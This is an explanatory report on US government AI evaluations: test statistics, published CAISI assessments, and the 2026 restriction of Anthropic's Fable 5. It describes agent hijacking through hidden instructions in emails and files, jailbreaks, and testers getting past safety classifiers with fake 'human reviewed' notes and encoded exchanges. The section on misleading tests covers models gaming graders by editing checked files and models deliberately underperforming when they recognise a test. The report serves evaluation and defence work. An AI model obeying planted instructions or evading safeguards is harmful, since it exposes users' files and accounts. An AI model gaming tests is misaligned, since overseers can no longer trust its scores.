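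*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between two meanings of accuracy that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the particular questions in a benchmark. Generalized accuracy is its expected performance on the wider population of similar questions. The interval of 53% to 67% is appropriate for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy, which treats the 200 tasks as fixed, so that the only uncertainty comes from the model's inconsistency. If the model always produced the same results on those tasks, its benchmark accuracy would be exactly 60%.

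The distinction also affects what evaluators gain from repeated attempts. If they run each of 200 tasks five times, they get 1,000 results from only 200 tasks. The repeats reduce the uncertainty from a model's inconsistency, but not the uncertainty about whether the 200 tasks are typical. Treating all 1,000 results as independent would make the estimate of generalized accuracy look more precise than it is.

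For a more detailed analysis, Keller and colleagues recommend considering a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question. In a simple version, the chance of success, p, is given by log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty. An AI model with an ability of 0.4 has about a 60% chance on a question of difficulty 0, but only about 35% on one of difficulty 1.

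The researchers used data from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks to show that this method can estimate uncertainty more efficiently than simple averages. It requires more assumptions, so evaluators should check that the formula fits their data. It can also help them find bad questions. In GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the AI models.

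NIST's *New Report* describes two tasks with the same average score, roughly 83%: reading simple tables and judging whether arguments were logically valid. The models' results on any one question were more consistent in the table task than in the logic task, but their scores varied more from question to question. This difference matters for hacking tests because more attempts help a model that succeeds at each task some of the time, but not one that always succeeds at some tasks and always fails at others.

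Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends measuring reliability as well as accuracy. Reliability matters most to a business that wants the same good result every day. An attacker who can easily retry may not mind an unreliable model, so poor reliability should not reassure evaluators much.

### Reporting the result

A useful report gives the number of tasks and attempts, the tools and budget, the safeguards in place, the grading method, and the score with an uncertainty interval. It should also describe what the model was compared with and the limits of the test. For example, solving 60% of simulated network tasks does not mean that the model could break into 60% of real companies.

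Evaluators may need to write more than one report. The developer needs enough detail to fix a problem, while a public version may have to leave out the test questions and any dangerous answers. It can usually still include the sample size, the uncertainty interval and a general description of the tasks. Without these, readers cannot tell whether a small difference between two models is meaningful.

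### How a test can mislead

Confidence intervals account for random variation but not for flaws in the test, such as weak elicitation, which makes a model seem less capable than it is. A common sign of weak elicitation is that the score keeps rising when evaluators add time, attempts or better tools. Another is that the model fails for trivial reasons, such as a broken tool or an answer in the wrong format. Evaluators should plot the score against the time or attempts allowed and read a sample of the failures. If the score is still rising at the highest limit they can test, they should report it as a lower bound on the model's capability.

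Leaked test items, by contrast, inflate a model's score. The clearest sign of a leak is a much better score on old public tasks than on new ones of similar difficulty. If a model solved 60% of 200 public tasks but only 40% of 200 new ones, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about 10 to 30 percentage points, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. The new tasks might be harder, though, so evaluators should check their difficulty with people or older models. Keeping test questions private reduces the risk of leaks but prevents outsiders from checking them for mistakes.

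A model can also exploit the grading by satisfying the scoring software without doing the task, for example by finding a stored answer or changing a file that the software checks. Evaluators should be suspicious of a success that is unusually fast, skips a necessary step, or occurs on a task with no valid solution. Reading successful attempts is therefore as important as reading failures. If 20 of the 120 successes in the earlier example were invalid, the score would fall from 60% to 50%. Exploiting the grading may itself be worrying, so evaluators should report it separately instead of deleting the result.

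A model that recognises a test may behave differently, either acting more cautiously than it would with a real user or deliberately doing badly on a dangerous task. Evaluators may find statements in its written reasoning that the situation looks artificial. They can also compare its behaviour in two versions of a scenario, one more realistic than the other. A large difference is a warning sign, although it could also arise because the realistic version is harder. No difference is weak evidence that testing leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, because it may have recognised both versions as tests.

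Many of these checks depend on reading the reasoning a model writes as it works, but a model may reach an answer without writing its reasoning down. This may be happening when a model gets difficult answers right with little written work, or when its written explanation doesn't match its actions.

Evaluators can examine a model's actions instead of its reasoning, but actions alone may not show whether the model failed a task by mistake or on purpose. Evaluators who report finding no sign of cheating should therefore state whether they could see the model's reasoning and how much of it they checked.

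## What published federal evaluations have found

CAISI and its predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, have published nine main evaluations of named models. Three cover American models, all from before February 2025, and six cover Chinese models.

| Published | Model | What the testers examined |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded (Anthropic) | Biology, hacking, software development, safeguards |
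| December 2024 | o1 (OpenAI) | Biology, hacking, software development |
| January 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | Agent hijacking |
| September 2025 | R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (DeepSeek) | Capability, cost, security, political narratives, adoption |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | Capability, censorship, adoption |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Capability, cost |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Capability, agent hijacking, safeguards |
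| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Hacking |
| September 2026 | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | Hacking |

### The 2024 tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The AI Safety Institute ran its first two public tests jointly with the British institute, now the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Anthropic gave the testers access to Sonnet before its release, and OpenAI did the same for o1. The Sonnet report appeared four weeks after the model's launch, and the o1 report about two weeks after that model's launch.

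The testers compared each model with earlier ones, and neither appeared sharply more dangerous. On 40 public hacking challenges, Sonnet solved about a third, roughly the same as the best comparison model. OpenAI's o1 solved 45%, against 35% for the best comparison model, a lead of four challenges that came largely from cryptography problems.

The American testers tried to bypass Sonnet's safeguards with publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, and most of them worked. The institutes called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources.

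NIST's list of CAISI publications contains no later report of a pre-deployment test on an American model.

### Agent hijacking and the flaws that companies repaired

In January 2025 the institute published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a study of agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, file or website that an AI agent will read. The researchers tested agents that ran on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used AgentDojo, a public test framework from ETH Zurich with simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tools. In each scenario the agent had an ordinary task and encountered a hidden instruction to do something else.

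AgentDojo had rated Sonnet among the models most resistant to hijacking, and its strongest existing attack succeeded only 11% of the time in the office setting. American and British testers then developed new attacks specifically for Sonnet on some of the office tasks and tested them on others. The best succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the system the agent works in.

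The researchers also added more serious goals for the attacker, such as running a program from an untrusted address, sending a user's cloud files to a stranger, and emailing phishing links to everyone the user was due to meet. Sonnet's agents frequently complied. Over five hijacking tasks, the average success rate was 57% for a single attempt and 80% after 25 attempts, so some attacks must have kept failing while others nearly always worked. The tasks also ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's files, and the average is a poor guide to how often either succeeds.

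The study covered one model in simulated settings, but it showed a general weakness in security testing. A developer can train a model to resist known attacks and score well without making it much safer against new ones.

CAISI found a similar problem in a commercial product in July 2025, when it tested ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. According to OpenAI's account that September, CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws that could have let a skilled attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI's engineers at first thought the product's other defences made the flaws useless, but CAISI combined the flaws with a hijacking attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

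Anthropic reported in the same month that government testers had got past an early version of its classifiers by inserting false notes claiming that a human had already reviewed the content. Anthropic patched that flaw. The testers also developed a universal jailbreak, one that works for many different harmful requests, by encoding the exchange so that the classifiers did not recognise it. Anthropic responded by changing the structure of its safeguards rather than just blocking that attack.

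These are the clearest public cases of federal testing changing a product. The accounts come from the companies, which benefit from looking cooperative, but the companies admit to specific failures that outsiders would not otherwise have known about. In Anthropic's case, it is hard to divide the credit between CAISI and UK AISI because the company describes much of their work together. All of the repairs improved protections, and none of the cases shows a developer cancelling a release or giving up a capability because of a federal test.

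### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI's longest list of published findings concerns DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose R1 model had attracted users around the world in early 2025. In its AI Action Plan, the White House had told CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and publish the results. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises tests of three DeepSeek models on 19 benchmarks, some public and some built privately by CAISI with universities and other agencies. CAISI compared the models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4.

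The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. CAISI republished many of the scores in December 2025, when it added Kimi K2 Thinking. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
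|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| MMMLU (knowledge) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
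| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

GPT-5 beat DeepSeek's V3.1 on all eight benchmarks, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's conclusion that "American AI dominates" depends on which American model is compared. V3.1 beat Opus 4 on GPQA and both mathematics tests, and it beat gpt-oss on six of the eight benchmarks. Of the American models in the group, only gpt-oss had open weights, as DeepSeek's models do, so it was the relevant comparison for a company that wanted to run a model on its own computers. V3.1 was more capable than gpt-oss except at hacking.

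The cost finding drew a similar objection. NIST reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance across 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified the model as GPT-5 mini, a cheaper relative of GPT-5. iHLS noted that CAISI had matched the models by performance rather than size. This is reasonable because customers care what a result costs. But the comparison supports a narrower claim than NIST's headline statement that DeepSeek lagged behind US models in cost, and it does not show what a company would pay to run the weights itself.

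The security results were worse for DeepSeek. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than agents on American frontier models to follow an attacker's hidden instructions. In the simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. NIST's summary does not include the underlying rates, so a twelvefold difference could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%. R1-0528 also answered 94% of openly malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models.

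CAISI also tested political content, because its mandate includes foreign influence. According to iHLS, CAISI asked 190 questions about Chinese history and politics. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025, so the security findings affected many users. CAISI tested how easily an attacker could misuse or mislead the models. NIST did not report a deliberate backdoor in its summary, although CAISI's mandate also includes looking for them.

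### How far Chinese models trail American ones

In its next, shorter report, CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable model yet from a Chinese developer, but only a modest improvement on V3.1. CAISI found that it still trailed GPT-5 and Opus 4 at hacking and software tasks that require a model to act on its own. Most of the scores in the table show modest gains over V3.1, but Kimi gained almost 14 points on CVE-Bench.

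In the censorship test, Kimi agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when asked in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had expanded its question set since September, so these figures are not comparable with the earlier ones.

In 2026 CAISI began to express the gap in months. It combined results from many benchmarks into one ability score for each model and found the American model with a similar score. CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, close to GPT-5. V4 scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, scored 1260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5 has about a 93% chance of solving a task that V4 has an even chance of solving.

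DeepSeek's own benchmarks had suggested that V4 lagged by about two months. CAISI attributed the difference to the choice of tests, because V4 did worse on benchmarks that DeepSeek had not reported, including two that were not public. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, which is good evidence that it did not pick them to make V4 look weak.

The cost result also counts against a suspicion of bias, because an agency that only wanted to promote American products would not have published it. CAISI compared V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it found that was neither much weaker nor much more expensive per token. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and the results ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

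Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier. The assessment also included scores for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

| Benchmark, % score | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
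| ExploitBench (hacking) | 21.4 | No score | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (software) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

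The science and mathematics scores are too close to the maximum to separate the models, but the PortBench scores separate them well. In PortBench, a model must rewrite a program in another programming language, and CAISI keeps the tasks private. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it well below even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

The lag in months depends on the measure. At hacking, CAISI rated GLM-5.2 equal to Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. UK AISI reached the same conclusion for short hacking tasks, but another of its comparisons matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.5, which was seven months older. The lag also understates the gap between developers if American companies have stronger unreleased models.

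### Hacking ability that anyone can download

It is more useful for defenders to know what an attacker can do with the open models. ExploitBench tests a model on 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and awards points for each stage the model reaches on the way to a working exploit. The most serious stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine.

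The British and American institutes published a joint test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a week after Moonshot AI launched the model and days before the planned release of its weights. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench but did not achieve code execution on any of the 41 flaws. The most capable models achieved it on 20 on average.

The institutes also ran Kimi K3 on UK AISI's 32-step network attack. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, so the institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had access. That one success shows that the model can complete the attack, but ten attempts are too few to estimate how often it would, and the true rate could be below 1% or above 40%. Mythos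 Preview had become the first model to complete the attack only three months earlier.

The institutes could run only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and their overall estimate of its hacking ability is based on ExploitBench alone. GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score rose from 21.4% in CAISI's own assessment to 24% in the joint one, without an explanation. Comparisons between models are therefore more reliable when the scores come from the same report.

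CAISI's September 17 assessment of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, found it the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model could build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview had done about five months before. Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives a slightly longer lag. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had predicted that this ability would spread, but Epoch's separate estimate makes Anthropic's account more credible.

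### Safeguards on models with open weights

CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards in two ways. It first gave the model 30 openly malicious hacking requests, and the model refused most of them, even with the best of 30 public jailbreaks. It then gave the model ten ExploitBench tasks, each of which involves working on an exploit for up to 300 turns without a stated malicious purpose, and the model never refused. A security researcher might set the same tasks, but an attacker can get the same help by not stating a malicious purpose.

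GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI scored whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answer was correct, so a detailed but useless answer would have counted against the model.

None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, a marked change from DeepSeek's results the year before. The Sonnet study is a reason for caution about that result, so CAISI also used software that searches for new attacks on each model. GLM-5.2 held out longer against these new attacks than other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American models.

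CAISI tested the American models with their classifiers on and the Chinese models without any added filters, as a user would encounter them when running the Chinese models on their own machine. For the capability tests, however, CAISI used American models with their classifiers off. An attacker has to choose between a weaker model that helps freely and a stronger one that may block the request, so comparing those options requires both sets of scores.

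Refusals also offer limited protection once a model's weights are public, because users can remove them by retraining the model or altering its weights. CAISI therefore treats its safeguard results as a minimum estimate of how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, so most attackers would not need to alter the model.

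### Influence on policy towards foreign models

The DeepSeek evaluation provided data to support a position the administration already held. The Navy had told its personnel to stop using DeepSeek in January 2025, eight months before CAISI published the evaluation. Lutnick used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The evaluation was more useful to companies choosing a model for an agent, because it showed that a hijacked agent might give away passwords.

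The 2026 reports had more practical implications for the government. Open-weight models were only months behind the best closed models at hacking, and no American agency could make a Chinese developer withhold an open-weight model. UK AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to repair their systems. This supports EO 14409's approach of giving trusted partners early access to strong models. Trump signed the order before CAISI tested GLM-5.2, so the later reports may have strengthened the case for it but could not have prompted it.

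The White House excluded open-weight models from its testing framework on August 4, within three weeks of CAISI publishing its GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 results. Those results are a reason to test American open-weight models more carefully, because the American models' safeguards would be just as easy to remove.

### The evaluations that remain unpublished

On May 5, 2026, NIST announced that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. Only six of the nine reports in the first table were public by then, so if each counts as one evaluation, CAISI had published at most 15% of its evaluations. The share may be much smaller, because NIST used the phrase "such evaluations" directly after describing tests under agreements with developers. CAISI tested the Chinese models without agreements, so read literally, NIST's total excludes those tests, and only the three reports on Sonnet and o1 would count.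 NIST did not define an evaluation, and it could have counted two tests of the same model separately.

System cards, the documents that developers publish with new models, confirm more testing. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 stated that both institutes had tested the model for weapons, hacking and autonomy risks before release, but it did not include their scores. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 that August also described testing by both. Developers write their own cards and can choose which outside findings to include, so a mention of CAISI is better evidence that CAISI tested the model than that the model passed.

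CAISI has published some results for American models as comparisons in its evaluations of Chinese models. Its report on GLM-5.2 includes scores for Mythos Preview with Anthropic's outer safeguards switched off. The scores show that Mythos was far ahead at writing exploits, but not whether CAISI considered it safe to release, what CAISI found on biological or chemical risks, or whether CAISI asked Anthropic to change anything.

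Outsiders therefore can't calculate how often a federal test finds a serious problem, or how often a developer fixes it. The repairs at OpenAI and Anthropic could be typical of the unpublished work or the best of it. CAISI also has not published its predictions about American models, so outsiders can't check for missed dangers by comparing those predictions with what happened after the models' release.

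## How test findings have affected releases

In June 2026, officials forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to limit the launch of another. These cases show more about how a finding can affect a release than anything CAISI has published. But the finding in the Anthropic case came from researchers at Amazon, not from a federal test.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, a week after Trump signed EO 14409. They share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work.

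In the weeks before Fable's launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat its safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a narrower way past the safeguards. Its researchers got Fable to identify several software flaws and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the finding to the government.

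On Friday, June 12, officials called Anthropic and asked it to take Fable down. The two sides describe the calls very differently. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company for not taking the request seriously. Multiple sources said the government had told Anthropic beforehand that this release would be the first test case for Trump's order. Another official told Politico, as quoted in Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, that the government imposed export controls only after "begging them for hours" to cooperate.

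A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials gave no details in the first call and only asked the company to pull the model within 90 minutes. The source also said Anthropic never refused to fix a problem. The two sides disagreed about whether its chief executive, Dario Amodei, could be reached, but neither disputes that officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the model. Fable was still available when the government moved to compel the company.

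At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that day, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

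Two weeks of talks followed, and Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington. On June 26 Lutnick wrote a second letter that exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure could then use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 stayed offline.

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour Amazon had reported. The company says the classifier blocks that technique over 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards. On June 30 the Commerce Department withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable became publicly available again the next day.

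The withdrawal came with conditions. Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its most advanced models, computing power for research, and technical staff to work with them. These promises added substantially to a testing relationship that had been voluntary, and Anthropic made them while the government was deciding whether the company could sell its best model.

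### How serious the safeguard failure was

Anthropic argued that the flaws Fable had identified were minor and already known. It gave the same tasks to other models, and several less capable ones found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit code. If those results are right, Amazon's technique would have given an attacker only what other models already offered.

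Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking ability of Mythos 5. But Anthropic said in its June 12 statement that the government had given it only verbal evidence of one potential, narrow bypass.

Outside specialists mostly supported Anthropic. Nearly 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, because the models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good". Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research. He told reporters that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the government's action, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), an Associated Press story published by AsiaOne.

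Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". This is the company's account, and CAISI might have put it less warmly. If it is accurate, the Commerce Department's own testers thought well of the safeguards whose failure had led the department to act, which may also count against the government.

Officials may have wanted time to secure government systems as much as they wanted the model fixed. One told Axios that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own systems, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. That would help explain why Mythos 5 came back first, even though it was less protected than Fable 5. Mythos 5 went to vetted organisations that could use it to defend themselves, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

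The public evidence supports Anthropic's view of how serious this bypass was. It does not settle whether a short delay was sensible for a model that, without its safeguards, could find and exploit flaws better than nearly any human expert. The delay took the model away from defenders as well as attackers, and from users in allied countries. The British MP Al Carns said British hospitals had been piloting it.

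### The export-control law behind the letter

Lutnick acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally publishes rules listing which exports need a licence and for which countries. A company that wilfully breaks the rules faces a criminal fine of up to $1 million, and individuals can go to prison for up to 20 years.

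BIS can act more quickly by sending an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a named item, even if the published rules do not require one. The company must then stop the exports, obtain a licence, or persuade the government to reverse its decision. The letter binds only that company. BIS has used such letters before, including to restrict Nvidia's sales of certain products to China, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

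According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter to Anthropic cited two legal grounds. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of the act, in title 50 of the U.S. Code, provides for interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

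Both grounds could be challenged. Section 4817 applies to technologies that the government has identified through a process involving several departments, so a challenger could ask whether that process covered Fable and Mythos. The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but Lutnick's letter restricted access by nationals of every country, including close allies. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using these grounds so broadly.

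#### Why a foreign employee's access can be an export

The act treats showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. If a Canadian engineer on a work visa opens the technical design of a controlled product at Anthropic's San Francisco office, the company may need the same licence as if it had emailed the design to Toronto. Permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign persons under the regulations.

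It is harder to say whether using an AI model transfers any technology. An engineer who works on the weights can learn how the model is built, but a customer who sends questions over the internet receives only answers, and the model stays on the developer's servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of software as outside export controls if no technology or source code was transferred. Those opinions were still on its website when Lutnick sent the letter.

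A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS explicit power over remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that lawmakers think BIS lacks that power now. That inference is reasonable but not certain, because Congress sometimes passes a law to remove doubt about a power an agency already has. The older opinions are a bigger problem for the government, which would have to explain why access to Fable was different from access to other software. It might argue that Fable's answers could themselves include controlled technical information.

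#### How little the courts can review

Companies usually challenge a federal decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside agency actions that are arbitrary or exceed the agency's authority. Congress exempted export controls from the act's provisions on judicial review and from the usual duty to publish a proposed rule and invite comments. A court therefore could not throw out Lutnick's letter under the act merely because his reasons were poor.

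A company can still argue that a control violates the Constitution. It can also argue that an official acted entirely outside the powers Congress granted, but the Supreme Court stressed in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025) that such claims rarely succeed. Judges are also likely to defer to the government on national security.

Anthropic did not sue, but one of its customers, Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, asked a court to block the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's authority. After Lutnick withdrew the requirement, the government could also argue that there was nothing left to block, though Legion could reply that he had kept the option of reimposing it. Anthropic had its models back 18 days after the letter, much faster than most lawsuits, and HSF Kramer suggests that negotiation may be the better strategy for other companies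 too. But negotiation leaves the legal questions unanswered for the next developer.

#### Who assessed the risk

In July, members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee questioned Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS. S&P Global (2026) reported that he would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had contacted the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model."

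When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said that assessing risk was the job of another part of the Commerce Department, and named CAISI. His answer did not establish that CAISI had examined Amazon's finding before Lutnick sent the letter. Kessler also said that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review ordinary export licence applications, but BIS can send an is-informed letter without their formal approval.

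In his testimony, he described CAISI as the assessor for BIS, which can restrict a model. Developers therefore have a reason to negotiate limits on how CAISI shares their test results. They could also ask for a chance to respond to any findings before CAISI passes them to BIS.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

While Fable was offline, officials asked OpenAI to limit an upcoming launch. On June 24, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government wanted the company to start with a short list of trusted partners and would be "approving access customer by customer". The request came out of talks with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office, according to Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*.

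OpenAI opened the limited preview on June 26 with about 20 customers. Its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), described them as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Altman's remark to his staff suggests that officials had a larger role than this implies, and the Associated Press reported that the administration had to approve the customers.

OpenAI had its own reasons for caution. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the family, found flaws and some components of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI judged that Sol was below its "critical" threshold for cyber risk but still wanted a phased release, because tests can't cover every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

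The narrow preview, however, was the government's idea. Altman wrote publicly that it replaced "the open access launch we were planning on", according to the Center for American Progress. OpenAI objected to making the arrangement permanent because it kept the best tools from users, businesses, security workers and foreign partners. The company said it had agreed to the preview because this seemed the surest way to a broad release within weeks, while it worked with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases."

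CAISI evaluated the model during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. Quartz (2026) reported that Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross also took part. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" in which federal reviewers raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve. The administration approved a broad public launch, which began 13 days after the preview, on July 9.

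Federal testing therefore affected the timing of this release much more directly than Fable's. It may also have improved the model's protections. But neither OpenAI nor the government has explained publicly which concerns CAISI raised and what the company changed, so outsiders can't judge whether any improvements were worth the delay.

### Gold Eagle and the partner lists

On July 14 the White House announced Gold Eagle, the software-flaw clearinghouse that Trump had ordered in EO 14409. It collects reports of flaws, ranks them, and coordinates scanning and repairs. The Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon, Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

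Three days later, CNBC reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the White House would also use Gold Eagle to decide which companies could use new models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen the members of their own early-access programmes, Project Glasswing and Daybreak.

The published description of Gold Eagle doesn't include approving partners. The law firm K&L Gates (2026) concluded that the announcement of Gold Eagle did not affect the model-access procedure in section 3 of EO 14409, which is a separate part of the order. Officials may have given Gold Eagle this task without announcing it, or CNBC's source may have confused two programmes that involve many of the same people. The GPT-5.6 preview is good evidence that the government was approving partners by late June, before Gold Eagle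 existed. The evidence that Gold Eagle later took over the approvals is weaker.

A company that wants early access has no obvious place to apply. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes membership in the trusted-partner programme as highly sought after and poorly understood outside the administration. A bank or hospital could ask the developer to propose it as a partner.

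### GPT-6 Astra and other autumn releases

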